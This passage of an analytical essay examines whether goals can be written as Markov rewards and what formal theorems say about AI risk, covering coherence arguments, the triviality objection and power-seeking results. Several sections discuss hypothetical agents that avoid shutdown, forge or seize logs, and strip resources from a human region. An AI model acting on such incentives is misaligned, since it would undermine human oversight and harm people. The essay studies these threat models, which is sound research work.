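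Skalse and Abate set a strict requirement: the reward function must rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. They set it because training in complex environments seldom finds the best policy. A reward function that only identifies the best policy may favour the wrong one among the policies that training does find.

### The axiom that turns a utility into a sum

A utility function u on histories can be any function, such as one that gives 1 to histories with an even number of steps and 0 to the rest. To split u into rewards for single steps, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. In their notation, t is a single step (what happens and what the agent does) rather than a time, and t·h is the history that begins with t and continues with h.

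The axiom requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories A and B multiplies the gap between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The factor may depend on the step but not on A or B:

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl[u(A)-u(B)\bigr].$$

One can state the axiom without utilities, as a comparison of two lotteries. Suppose γ(t) = 1, A is a week's holiday, B is a week's work and t is a visit to the dentist. In both lotteries, a coin toss determines whether you get the holiday or the work. In the first, you must see the dentist before the holiday if you get it, and in the second, before the work. The axiom requires you to be indifferent between the lotteries, even though the dentist visit delays the holiday in one and the work in the other.

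The *Markov Reward Theorem* states that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if it has a utility function of the form

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

For the proof, set the utility of the empty history to 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the history that contains only the step t. With h for A and the empty history for B, the axiom becomes u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which rearranges to the equation. Conversely, if the equation holds, subtracting u(t·B) from u(t·A) cancels r(t) and gives the axiom.

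Applying the equation three times to a three-step history gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). This is the discounted return if γ(t) is a constant below 1, and the plain sum if γ(t) is always 1. So the theorem covers somewhat more than the reward-function model, which uses the same discount factor at every step.

A simple goal can violate the axiom. Suppose the owner of the office robot values the first coffee at 1, any further coffee at 0, and a broken vase at −5 no matter when it breaks. Let t be the delivery of a coffee. Then r(t) = 1, and two deliveries should also be worth 1, so 1 + γ(t) × 1 = 1 and γ(t) must be 0. But a delivery followed by a broken vase should be worth −4, so 1 + γ(t) × (−5) = −4 and γ(t) must be 1. No single value of γ(t) satisfies both equations. With γ(t) = 0, the robot could smash vases after the first coffee without losing any reward, and with γ(t) = 1,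 it would earn a second reward for a coffee that nobody wants.

More generally, under a Markov reward, the past cannot reverse the order of possible futures. If A is better than B, then t·A is better than t·B for every t with γ(t) above 0. But a past promise can change which plan is better. Going to the library may be better for somebody who promised a friend a book and worse for somebody who promised nothing. Both people could have the same goal, to keep their promises and otherwise enjoy the afternoon, but a Markov reward cannot express that goal unless the state records the promise.

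### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

One can also describe a goal by the behaviour it calls for. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. For each definition, they find a task and an environment in which no Markov reward captures the task. One example with two states and two actions shows this for all three definitions.

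An agent alternates forever between two rooms, starting in room 1. Each room has a button a and a button b, and the agent presses one of them on each visit. The task is to use each button in exactly one room. The acceptable policies are ab (a in room 1, b in room 2) and ba. The policies aa and bb are unacceptable.

The agent visits the rooms at the same times whatever it presses, so the discounted number of visits to each room is fixed. Call these numbers W₁ and W₂. The return of ab is then

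$$V(ab) = W_1\, r(1,a) + W_2\, r(2,b),$$

and the other three returns have the same form. If we add V(ab) and V(ba), each of the four rewards appears once with its weight. The same happens if we add V(aa) and V(bb), so

$$V(ab)+V(ba) = V(aa)+V(bb).$$

If ab and ba are both optimal, with return M, then V(aa) and V(bb) add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, because M is the highest possible return, so both equal M. Therefore, any reward function that makes the two acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal.

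If the buttons affect where the agent goes, the sums may not match, but a similar argument works as long as the agent visits both rooms under every policy. Whether an action is optimal in a room depends on its immediate reward and the best return available afterwards, not on which of several equally good actions the agent picks in the other room. So if one optimal policy presses a in room 1 and another presses a in room 2, a policy that presses a in both rooms is also optimal.

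The task violates the axiom of temporal γ-indifference, because the agent's choice in room 1 reverses its preference in room 2. It should prefer b after pressing a, and a after pressing b. In a more natural example from Abel and colleagues, a robot on a grid may travel in any of the four directions but must keep to the one it chooses. No reward based on its position makes all four straight-line policies optimal without making other policies optimal too.

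They also describe a much less important failure, in which a task requires the agent to press button a in a room it never enters. No reward function can rank a policy that would press a there above one that would press b, because the two policies produce identical histories. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks from the start because they hold that a goal concerns what happens.

To find out whether inexpressible tasks are rare, Abel and colleagues wrote a program that takes an environment and a set of acceptable policies and either returns a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. They ran it on 200 random sets of policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings some of the tasks were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. More tasks were expressible when the acceptable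 policies only had to have a higher return than every unacceptable one, rather than all be optimal. The task with the two buttons is still inexpressible under this looser condition, because the acceptable pair and the unacceptable pair have the same average return.

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves the two-button task with two reward functions. Pressing b earns 1 on the first and −1 on the second, and pressing a earns 0 on both. A policy is acceptable if its return is at least 2 on the first and at least −8 on the second, which means the discounted number of b presses must be between 2 and 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, that number is 4.74 for ab, 5.26 for ba, 0 for aa and 10 for bb. So ab and ba are acceptable, while aa fails the first requirement and bb fails the second.

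Miura proves that a set of reward functions, each with a minimum return, can pick out any set of acceptable deterministic policies, provided that no unacceptable policy takes the same actions in the same states equally often as an acceptable one. This never takes more reward functions than there are unacceptable policies, and it can take fewer, because one reward function can rule out several policies. If bb were the only acceptable policy in the two rooms, for example, the first reward function with a minimum return of 6 would be enough. But together the reward functions and their minimum returns only sort policies into acceptable and unacceptable, so they no longer give the agent a quantity to maximise.

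### Caution about gambles, and goals about what is possible

People often accept a lower average return for more certainty. They may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, which averages 5.5. Economists represent this by applying a function that rises more slowly as returns grow, such as a square root, to each return before averaging. The square root of 5 is about 2.24, while half the square root of 11 is about 1.66, so the certain return scores higher.

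Markov rewards cannot express this caution either. Suppose the agent collects coins and the utility of a history is the square root of the number of coins. The first coin adds 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32. A Markov reward has to be the same for every coin, because it cannot depend on how many the agent already has.

Skalse and Abate prove that, when the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, a designer cannot choose Markov rewards that keep the same ranking of outcomes that are certain but add caution about uncertain ones. If two Markov reward functions rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, the returns under one equal the returns under the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so both lead to the same choices between gambles. The theorem covers all sequences of states and actions, including those that a particular environment rules out. But in an environment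 shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each end point and all the reward comes at the end, the designer can apply any function to the return, and so can add caution.

Bowling and colleagues give an example in which caution also changes the best policy. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability, and then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 more. Its score is the average total minus a penalty for variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first number.

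Some other goals concern what the agent *could* do. Skalse and Abate call these *modal* tasks and give the example of an instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. An agent can obey this instruction without ever going back. Whether it has obeyed depends on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on where the agent went.

An ordinary reward function can express a modal task in any single known environment. If a door in the office locks behind the robot, the designers can give a negative reward for every state on the far side. But if somebody later wedges the door open, the reward function still penalises trips through it, although they are now harmless. If another door begins to lock, the function doesn't penalise the trips through it that have become harmful. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function expresses a modal task in every environment,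 except when the task doesn't really depend on the environment. Many ideas for making AI systems avoid side effects are modal tasks, because they require an agent to keep options open.

### Adding memory to the state

Many of these failures disappear if the state includes more about the past. The office robot's state needs only one more entry, recording whether it has already delivered a coffee. The coin collector's state needs a running total of coins, and the reward for the nth coin can then be √n − √(n − 1). For the robot that must keep to one direction, the state needs to include its first move.

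A general version works for every goal that satisfies the first four axioms, and Bowling and colleagues point out how simple it is. Let the state be the entire history so far, and let the reward at each step be the change in utility that the step produces. If hₖ is the history after k steps, the undiscounted sum is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[u(h_k)-u(h_{k-1})\bigr] = u(h_n)-u(h_0).$$

When these rewards are summed, all the terms cancel except the utility of the complete history and the utility of the starting point, which the agent cannot change. Maximising their expected sum is therefore the same as maximising expected utility. On this reading, Sutton's hypothesis is true of every goal with a utility function.

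Treating each history as a separate state makes the number of states very large. In a world with 10 states, 20 steps can produce 10²⁰ different sequences of states, and a table of rewards would need an entry for each. A computer that filled in a billion entries a second would take about 3,200 years to finish. An agent that learns from experience has the same problem, because it will almost never see the same history twice. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason for studying Markov rewards.

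The more of the past a goal depends on, the more states the model needs. If the model starts with 10 states, adding a yes-or-no entry raises the number to 20, a clock with 20 settings raises it to 200, and a count of 0 to 20 coins raises it to 210. The states need to include a full record of the past only if nearly every detail matters to the goal in its own way. It is hard to say where people's actual goals fall between these extremes. Promises, debts and grudges all depend on particular past events, but most past events create none of them.

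Memory also can't make a goal expressible as summed rewards if the goal has no utility function. The taxi's energy limit violates independence even if the taxi remembers every journey, because the limit applies to an average over the different ways its days could have gone. A penalty for variance also violates independence. A certain 0 and a certain 10 both have zero variance, but a coin toss between them has a variance of 25, so the score of the mixture isn't the average of the two scores. Memory lets the agent in the example above follow the best policy, but it can't turn the whole ranking into an expected sum.

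Designers can also specify a goal in forms other than summed rewards over states. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways to specify an objective. They count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. None of the 17 is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current methods.

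Several of the more practical languages are also incomparable, meaning that each can express a task the others cannot. One is *linear temporal logic*, whose formulas are built from words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" and are either true or false of a trajectory. "Eventually reach the goal" scores an arrival at step 5 the same as one at step 5,000, whereas a discounted reward for arriving favours the earlier one. Another is the *reward machine*, a small automaton that tracks progress through a task and switches between reward functions accordingly, which is a compact way to add memory. A third is the average reward over an endless run. The choice between discounting and averaging therefore affects which goals a designer can express.

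### Which failures matter to the risk argument

The risk argument requires that dangerous goals can be written as summed rewards over states, but it doesn't require Sutton's hypothesis to be true. Many dangerous goals are easy to write this way. For an AI that wants as many tiny pictures of smiling humans as possible, r(s) can be the number of such pictures in state s. This reward requires no memory, and its sum over a long horizon satisfies all five axioms.

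Skalse and Abate observe more generally that any policy that always chooses the same action in the same state is optimal for some Markov reward function. That function gives a reward of 1 for each action the policy would choose and 0 for every other action. This applies to harmless behaviour as well as dangerous behaviour, so the construction is no evidence that dangerous goals are common.

Inexpressible goals matter more when they are the designers' goals. If what the designers want breaks one of the axioms, there is no true reward function r for the proxy r̂ to match, so any reward function they specify is imperfect. This supports premise A1 for a reason unrelated to the difficulty of defining a human or a smile, but it doesn't show that the imperfection is serious. Skalse and Abate leave open how much one can lose by replacing a goal that has several parts with the closest single reward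 function.

Knowing whether a goal is expressible does little to show whether it gives the agent a reason to seize resources, which premise A2 requires. The coin collector with the square-root utility and the robot that values only the first coffee both need memory in the state. But the collector gains from every further coin, while the robot gains nothing from further coffees. A designer who chose goals because no Markov reward could express them would therefore get some that give the agent a reason to seize resources and some that don't.

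A theorem about summed rewards would not cover goals that cannot be written that way. The weak version of *Extinction-level Goodhart's law* is about virtually any goal specification, and Kovarik and colleagues deliberately leave room for goals that are not reward functions. A proof that nearly all summed rewards are dangerous would cover the picture-maker and, with enough memory in the state, every goal that has a utility function. For the taxi with its energy limit, or an agent that puts lives before money without exception, one would have to show separately that the agent would gain from taking the world apart.

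## Whether the model is too general to predict anything

Once the state can record the past, summed rewards can express every goal that has a utility function. This generality is a problem for the risk argument. If anything an AI could do would fit some reward function, then saying that the AI maximises a reward function rules out no behaviour.

### A reward function for every behaviour

Suppose an office robot that seems to have no goal spins on the spot until its battery goes flat after 50 steps, although there is a charger right next to it. We can still define a reward function that this behaviour maximises. The state is the full history so far, and the reward is 1 whenever the action is what this robot would do after that history, and 0 otherwise. Once the battery is flat, the robot can only lie still, so lying still also gets a reward of 1. Over 1,000 steps, spinning until the battery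 dies returns 1,000, while any other behaviour, such as rolling over to the charger, returns at most 999.

The recipe works only for policies without randomness. A constant reward works for a robot that tosses a coin before every move, because every policy is optimal under that reward.

This is the *triviality objection*, and it matters to the argument because premise A2, that a misspecified goal creates incentives to disrupt the environment, is false of the spinning robot's reward function. The robot gains nothing from electricity, money or spare parts. It also loses nothing if somebody unplugs it at step 10, because it then earns 1 a step for lying still. Small errors in the function usually have mild effects too. If its author gets one entry wrong, the robot takes one wrong action. That action may be a bad one, but the error gives the robot no reason to do anything else.

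*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) sets out the objection, although Grace disagrees with it. The crucial step in her reconstruction is that not all behaviour endangers humanity, so a concept of goal-directedness that fits any behaviour cannot imply that AI is dangerous.

### Coherence arguments

The objection arose as a reply to *coherence arguments*, which are meant to show that any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximised expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky presents several in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. In one, a man prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He has a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a cent to swap it for pineapple. He then swaps for onion and back to mushroom, both for free, and ends up with the slice he started with and one cent less. Yudkowsky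 calls this a *dominated strategy*, because another strategy (keeping the slice) does strictly better.

A second example explains where the numbers come from. A hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three people, he could have saved more lives with the same money. To avoid such waste, he has to act as if he had a single price for a life, at least when each option is small compared with his budget. Arbital adds that he need not have this price in mind, and that the argument doesn't determine what anyone should value.

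Applied to AI, the argument is that a very capable agent will not waste resources in ways that humans can spot, so it will look to us like an expected utility maximiser. Thornley (2023) notes in *There are no coherence theorems* that writers typically go on to suggest that such an agent will acquire power and resist being shut down.

In 2018 Rohin Shah argued that coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* condenses his argument into two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. So an agent can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. The comment accepts this argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

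On Shah's view, the man with the pizza is like the traveller who pays to go round three cities. If he enjoys the swapping, he hasn't wasted his cent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that any observed history is consistent with coherence, because the agent's utility function could rate that history above all others.

### What the theorems prove

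Thornley disputes the link between incoherence and sure losses, which Shah's objection does not challenge. Coherence arguments depend on a supposed theorem that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley examined the theorems cited for this claim and found that none of them establishes it.

The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern and similar theorems by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey identify the preferences that a utility function can represent. None of them involves losses. *Dutch book* arguments involve sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The *complete class theorem* concerns dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

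Completeness is the axiom Thornley doubts most. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make you prefer that pot. If you still have no preference after the dollar is added, you have a *preferential gap*. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to give the egg and the album the same number and the egg with the dollar a higher one, which would mean you prefer the egg with the dollar to the album.

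An agent with such gaps could make trades that leave it worse off, but its preferences don't force it to. It could start with the egg and the dollar, swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, which would leave it a dollar worse off. Thornley's agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so after the first swap it keeps the album. He shows that an agent can follow this rule without ever acting against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published arguments from sure loss for all four axioms, but those for the other three assume completeness, so they don't apply to this agent.

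Shah replied in the comments with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every move from one possible world to another, and no round trip can make it pay a positive total. Then its strict preferences cannot be circular. Thornley accepted this but pointed out that ruling out circular preferences is much weaker than showing that the agent has a utility function. Shah had already noted that his theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. By the end they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed only about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the disputed claim more precisely and presents a proof that it is false in general.

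Thornley's claim that no utility function can represent some agents is compatible with Shah's claim that some utility function fits any behaviour, because they mean different things by a utility function. Thornley's has to assign numbers to the egg, the album and the dollar, whatever the agent has turned down before, while Shah's can assign numbers to whole histories, so "kept the album after giving up the egg and the dollar" can have a high number of its own. In the reward-function model, some reward function makes Thornley's rule optimal, but only if the state includes a record of rejected options.

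This is a problem for the coherence arguments. Maximising expected utility constrains an agent's behaviour if utility is assigned to a fixed list of outcomes, but a capable agent may be able to violate that constraint without loss. If utility is assigned to histories instead, every agent satisfies the constraint, including the spinning robot.

### Allowing only rewards on the outside world

One reply is to consider only goals about the world outside the agent. In *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes usefully distinguishes *preferences over future states* from other kinds of preferences. An agent with preferences over future states chooses between courses of action by comparing the world after each one, usually long after. Other kinds of preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. Byrnes gives the example of going to a football game, a concept that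 covers what you do and expect during the outing as well as its results. When a commenter described an agent that wants diamonds in one era of the universe and paperclips in the next, Byrnes counted this as a preference over future states, because what happens during the course of action still plays no big role.

A sum of rewards over states includes both the rewards an agent receives while carrying out a plan and those it receives afterwards, in proportions that depend on the horizon. If a plan takes 20 steps, the agent receives the first 20 rewards while carrying it out. Those are 80% of the rewards if the horizon is 25 steps, and 2% if it is 1,000.

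The restriction excludes some behaviour. In the three rooms, for example, circling is optimal only if every room has the same reward. But the restriction still permits constant rewards and a reward of 1 for lying in a corner. A robot with the corner reward has no use for resources unless something might move it.

Coherence arguments don't justify the restriction either. Ngo points out in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* that no coherence theorem requires utility to be assigned to states rather than histories. The restriction also excludes reasonable goals, such as his example of writing a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. No single state shows whether the author has succeeded, because records can disappear or be false. Adding up a reward of 1 for every year with a reader doesn't capture the goal, because a book that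 misses one year still gets 999 out of 1,000 even though its author has failed.

The restriction also stops working once the state contains even a little memory. Adding a clock that runs 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 to the three rooms makes nine states. Suppose the reward is 1 for being in A at 0, B at 1 and C at 2, and 0 for the other six combinations. An agent that starts in A at 0 then earns 1 at every step by circling, and any other route earns less. If the clock instead counts every step to the end of the horizon, a reward function can favor any fixed itinerary in the same way.

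Ngo applies his point about the returning traveller to ordinary choices. A woman can consistently refuse an ice cream and accept one a second later, because accepting the second offer leads to a state in which she remembers refusing the first, and accepting the first would not have. If states include memories, no series of choices can prove an agent incoherent.

Leaving the agent's memory out of the state, while keeping everything else, only partly answers the triviality objection, because the outside world contains records too, such as a building's log of where its robot has been. Rewarding the robot when the log shows it circling can make it circle, but only if forging the log isn't easier. If forging is easier, the robot has a reason to take control of the log, which is the kind of instrumental incentive that the risk argument needs. So outside records bring the objection back in full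 only if the agent cannot tamper with them.

People use judgement to decide which details of a state matter. For instance, they ignore the exact pattern of static on a television, but no theorem requires an AI to ignore it. Ngo concludes that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real behaviour. He prefers Shah's notion of goal-directedness, which is explicitly subjective.

### Requiring a short description

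Another reply lets rewards depend on the past but requires the reward function to have a short description. Few sequences of actions are the unique best under such a function. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 moves, each to the left or to the right. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of moves, but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 100 bits. Each description specifies at most one reward function, and each reward function makes at most one sequence better than all the others. So fewer than one sequence in 2⁹⁰⁰ is the unique best under a reward function with such a short description. If a robot's moves formed one of these sequences, we would learn something about the robot.

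Memory doesn't undermine this reply, because the description gets longer as the dependence on the past gets more detailed. The three-position clock adds very little length, so circling still passes the test, but an arbitrary itinerary of 1,000 moves usually adds too much to pass.

But short reward functions need not be dangerous. "1 for every left turn" and "1 for being switched off" are both short. The reply also assumes that the AI's goal is short in some particular language, but a concept that takes one word in English may take millions of numbers in a neural network. Simple behaviour can also sometimes be explained without a goal. For example, a thermostat follows a short rule that is enough to predict everything it does.

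### Claiming only that most reward functions are dangerous

Defenders of the risk argument can also make the weaker claim that most reward functions, rather than all of them, make it optimal to gather resources. The spinning robot is then a harmless exception. There are theorems of this kind, but "most" depends on how reward functions are counted, and when rewards depend on histories, the count depends on what the histories record.

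Suppose a robot can either let somebody switch it off now or stay on for ten more steps, with two possible actions at each. Suppose also that each complete history has a random value, drawn independently from the same range. If switching off leads to only one history, the best of the 1,025 histories is almost certainly among the 1,024 in which the robot stays on. But if the switch cuts power only to the motors, and the history also records the commands that the program keeps sending, there are 1,024 histories either way, and the robot is as likely to favour being switched off as staying on.

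This reply also assumes that the AI's reward function resembles a random draw. Designers don't choose reward functions at random, so the assumption needs support from an argument about the functions they do choose.

### Appealing to what designers want

People build AI systems to get results, such as working software or a delivered coffee, and often train them by grading those results. They wouldn't want a robot that spins until its battery dies. According to this reply, people mostly specify outcomes, so the exotic reward functions behind the triviality objection are irrelevant.

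Shah's position is close to this. In the comments under Thornley's post, he wrote that coherence theorems alone cannot establish AI risk, and that one also has to argue that the AI will be goal-directed. He thinks there are plausible arguments for that which don't depend on coherence. Grace gives coherence a larger role, as a force that pushes agents towards consistently acting to make certain favoured outcomes more likely.

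This reply still holds when the state includes memory, because it concerns the reward functions people actually write rather than all those they could write. For example, a designer who adds an entry for "coffee already delivered" to the state has not written a reward for spinning.

The reply is an empirical claim, though, and it could be wrong. A system trained on results may acquire some other goal, or its designers, who also care about how an AI gets its results, may write that into the specification. Ngo mentions Eric Drexler's proposal to build AI out of services that each have limited time and resources, a constraint that rewards on single states cannot express. Byrnes thinks an AI could have both kinds of preferences and be only modestly less powerful than one that cares purely about the distant future. His critic in the comments suspects that the part of such an AI that cares about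 outcomes would exploit the rest.

### Representing behaviour and predicting it

Suppose somebody has watched the spinning robot for 49 steps and considers two reward functions. One gives 1 for every step of spinning, and the other gives 1 for every step in which the robot does whatever this robot does. Both fit the record. The battery is about to run out, and ten steps on the charger would allow another 50 steps of spinning. Over 1,000 steps, a robot that recharges each time spins for 840 steps, while one that lets its battery die spins for 50. The first function therefore predicts that the robot will go to the charger, while the second predicts nothing, because nobody can tell which action it rewards next until the robot has acted.

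If the robot then ignores the charger, the observer learns that it was not maximising its number of spins. The second function still fits, but it would have fitted equally well if the robot had recharged. So even if a reward function can represent behaviour, that is no evidence that the function can predict what happens next.

To predict behaviour from a goal, one has to state the goal before the behaviour occurs. This is easy for a specification, because the designers have written r̂ down or trained on it, and one can work out what maximising it would involve in a new situation. It is harder for an acquired goal, which one has to infer from behaviour in some situations and test in others. The risk argument concerns an AI powerful enough to take the world apart. Nobody has observed such an AI, so the argument needs a reward function that someone can state in advance and a reason to think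 that the AI will maximise it.

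## From a misspecified reward function to catastrophe: the formal results

Several theorems start from a reward function, or a class of them, and derive what an agent that maximised it exactly would do. None of them proves the whole argument from a misspecified reward function to human extinction. Each proves part of it and relies on assumptions for the rest, so the assumptions matter as much as the results.

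### Why most reward functions favour keeping options open

Suppose an agent can go left or right. The left path leads to a dead end, a state it can never leave, which could stand for being switched off. The right path leads to a hub, from which the agent goes on to one of three end states and stays there for ever. We know nothing about the agent's reward function except that the rewards of different states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. If the discount factor γ is close to 1, the single step in the hub hardly matters, and the best choice depends on the reward in the state where the agent ends up. Each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are reached through the hub, so going to the hub is optimal with probability 3/4.

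If the draws are uniform between 0 and 1, we can work out the probability for any γ. The dead end earns some reward D per step. The hub route is worth (1 − γ)H + γM per step, where H is the reward in the hub and M is the highest of the three rewards beyond it. Since D falls below any given number X between 0 and 1 with probability X, the probability that the hub is better equals the average value of the hub route:

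$$(1-\gamma)\cdot\tfrac12+\gamma\cdot\tfrac34=\tfrac12+\tfrac{\gamma}{4}.$$

An agent with a γ of 0 considers only the next step, so neither side is favoured. At a γ of 0.9, the probability is 0.725.

Turner and colleagues (2021) proved general theorems of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, using the reward-function model itself with finitely many states and a discount factor. Thorstad (2024) restates their results in a simplified form in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle its values among the states in every possible way, so the theorems don't need independent draws. If the four final states have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, 18 of the 24 arrangements put the 4 beyond the hub. "Most reward functions favour the hub" means that, whatever the starting values, at least as many arrangements favour the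 hub as favour the dead end.

The general theorem compares two actions by the futures they open up, where a future is described by how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. The first action tends to be optimal if swapping the names of some states turns every future open after the second action into one open after the first. The theorem also requires that no third action leads to the states on either side. At the fork, these conditions hold for every γ if the agent can also stay in the hub for ever.

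Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as the best reward per step the agent can obtain from the next step on, averaged over the reward functions it might have. If rewards are drawn uniformly, the dead end has a power of 1/2 and the hub 3/4.

Modellers tend to represent shutdown as a dead end, because an agent that has been switched off usually stays off. For most reward functions, optimal policies then avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when γ is close to 1. This conjecture is closer to premise A2 than the theorems are. The theorems also don't involve misspecification, because they contain no true reward function to compare with the agent's.

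### What counting reward functions leaves open

Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. Many people would find money useful, for example, but few would rob a bank for it. The risk argument requires a stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The theorems of Turner and colleagues do not establish this. They are compatible with an agent that switches itself off because its reward is highest in the off state.

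Thorstad's most important objection is that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers. Suppose the designers know which state is the dead end and give it a reward of 0.99, while the three states beyond the hub still have uniform random rewards. With γ close to 1, the hub is now optimal only if one of those three rewards exceeds 0.99, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Designers may find it hard to specify such a reward, but that is premise A1, for which the theorems provide no evidence. Counting shuffled reward functions is a good guide only if designers and training could easily have produced them.

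Thorstad then uses the same counting method to argue against the original conclusion. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that the agent can move between but never leave, and in which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has nine states and three end states lie beyond the hub. Dreamland then contains nine of the twelve states that could have the highest reward, so with γ close to 1, three quarters of the reward functions favour it. A defender of the original argument can accept this, but then designers could avoid the danger by offering the agent a Dreamland. Alternatively, a defender can say that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. But then the rewards aren't like independent draws, and the original count is no longer justified.

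The second reply is more plausible, and it shows that counting states is not enough to predict what an AI would do. It doesn't affect arguments that start from a particular reward function, such as the earlier example in which a long horizon makes disabling the off switch worthwhile.

Thorstad also objects to the kind of agent these models assume. He thinks it odd to credit an AI with enough intelligence to overpower humanity but model it using simple reinforcement learning, which psychologists consider inadequate for human thought. He also points out that the agents lack moral motivation. Somebody who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her. The fact that three of these four acts are wrong gives us no reason to expect a fairly decent person to choose one of them. These objections show that the theorems don't apply to every intelligent agent, but not that an AI which did maximise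 a reward function would be safe, since understanding that an act is wrong doesn't change the reward for it.

The strength of the tendency to seek power is also unclear. Thorstad reports that Dmitri Gallow, who assumes little about the designers, finds only a tendency to preserve options, preserve current goals and leave less of the future to chance. Gallow also argues that disempowering people might not preserve an agent's options, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

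Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who defend the view that alignment may well fail, accept that some traditional arguments for power-seeking may not work if we are totally ignorant of an AI's goals, though they say the question is still under investigation and cite recent work by Tarsney. They suggest strengthening the argument with assumptions about the AI's circumstances. If people kept replacing AI systems with better ones, taking the products of their labour and frustrating their goals, those systems would have more reason to seek power. The argument would then depend on a claim about how people will treat AI instead of a count of possible goals, and that claim would need separate evidence.

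### Taking resources from what matters less

An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), which Thorstad also examines, deals with resources directly. They divide the universe into regions. At each step, every region has a utility that depends on its state, and the agent maximises the undiscounted sum of these utilities over all regions and a finite number of steps. The agent's goal is therefore a sum of rewards on states, where the reward at each step is the sum of the regions' utilities.

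Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region but can extract more resources from it than it puts in. If spending the surplus elsewhere would improve on the best plan that leaves the region alone, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region. If the agent cares about the region, but the region's best and worst states differ in utility by at most c, this still holds when the gain elsewhere exceeds c.

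Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. A bit can be 1, 0 or X, which means disordered. Turning a 1 into an X yields a unit of energy, which can be used to turn a 0 into a 1. The reward at each step is the number of 1s in each region times that region's weight, added up over all regions. Suppose people live in a region with a weight of 1, while another region has a weight of 1.01 and plenty of 0s. Each time the agent turns a 1 into an X in the human region and uses the energy to make a 1 in the other region, the reward rises by 0.01 at every later step. The agent therefore uses up all the 1s in the human region, although it values them almost as much as those in the other region.

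Thorstad replies that the designers choose the weights and could easily give the human region the largest one. The agent would then move resources into that region. This works if people want as many 1s as possible, but if they care about the pattern of bits, a larger weight gives the agent more reason to overwrite that pattern with 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that human preferences are complicated and differ from the agent's, but, as Thorstad points out, their theorems don't show this. It is an additional assumption that plays the role of A1 in the argument.

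### Leaving out something people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell include the misspecification in the model. They describe each state by its *attributes*, the features of the world that people value. The true utility depends on all of them, while the proxy omits at least one. The agent changes the state to increase the proxy's value, within the limits of its resources. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues summarise Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main result as conditions under which every proxy that omits an attribute is catastrophic.

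For example, suppose a budget of 10 is divided between two attributes, x and y. The true utility is √x + √y, and the proxy is √x. If the budget is split equally, the true utility is √5 + √5, or about 4.47. The agent then moves the whole budget to x, which raises the proxy from 2.24 to 3.16 and lowers the true utility to 3.16.

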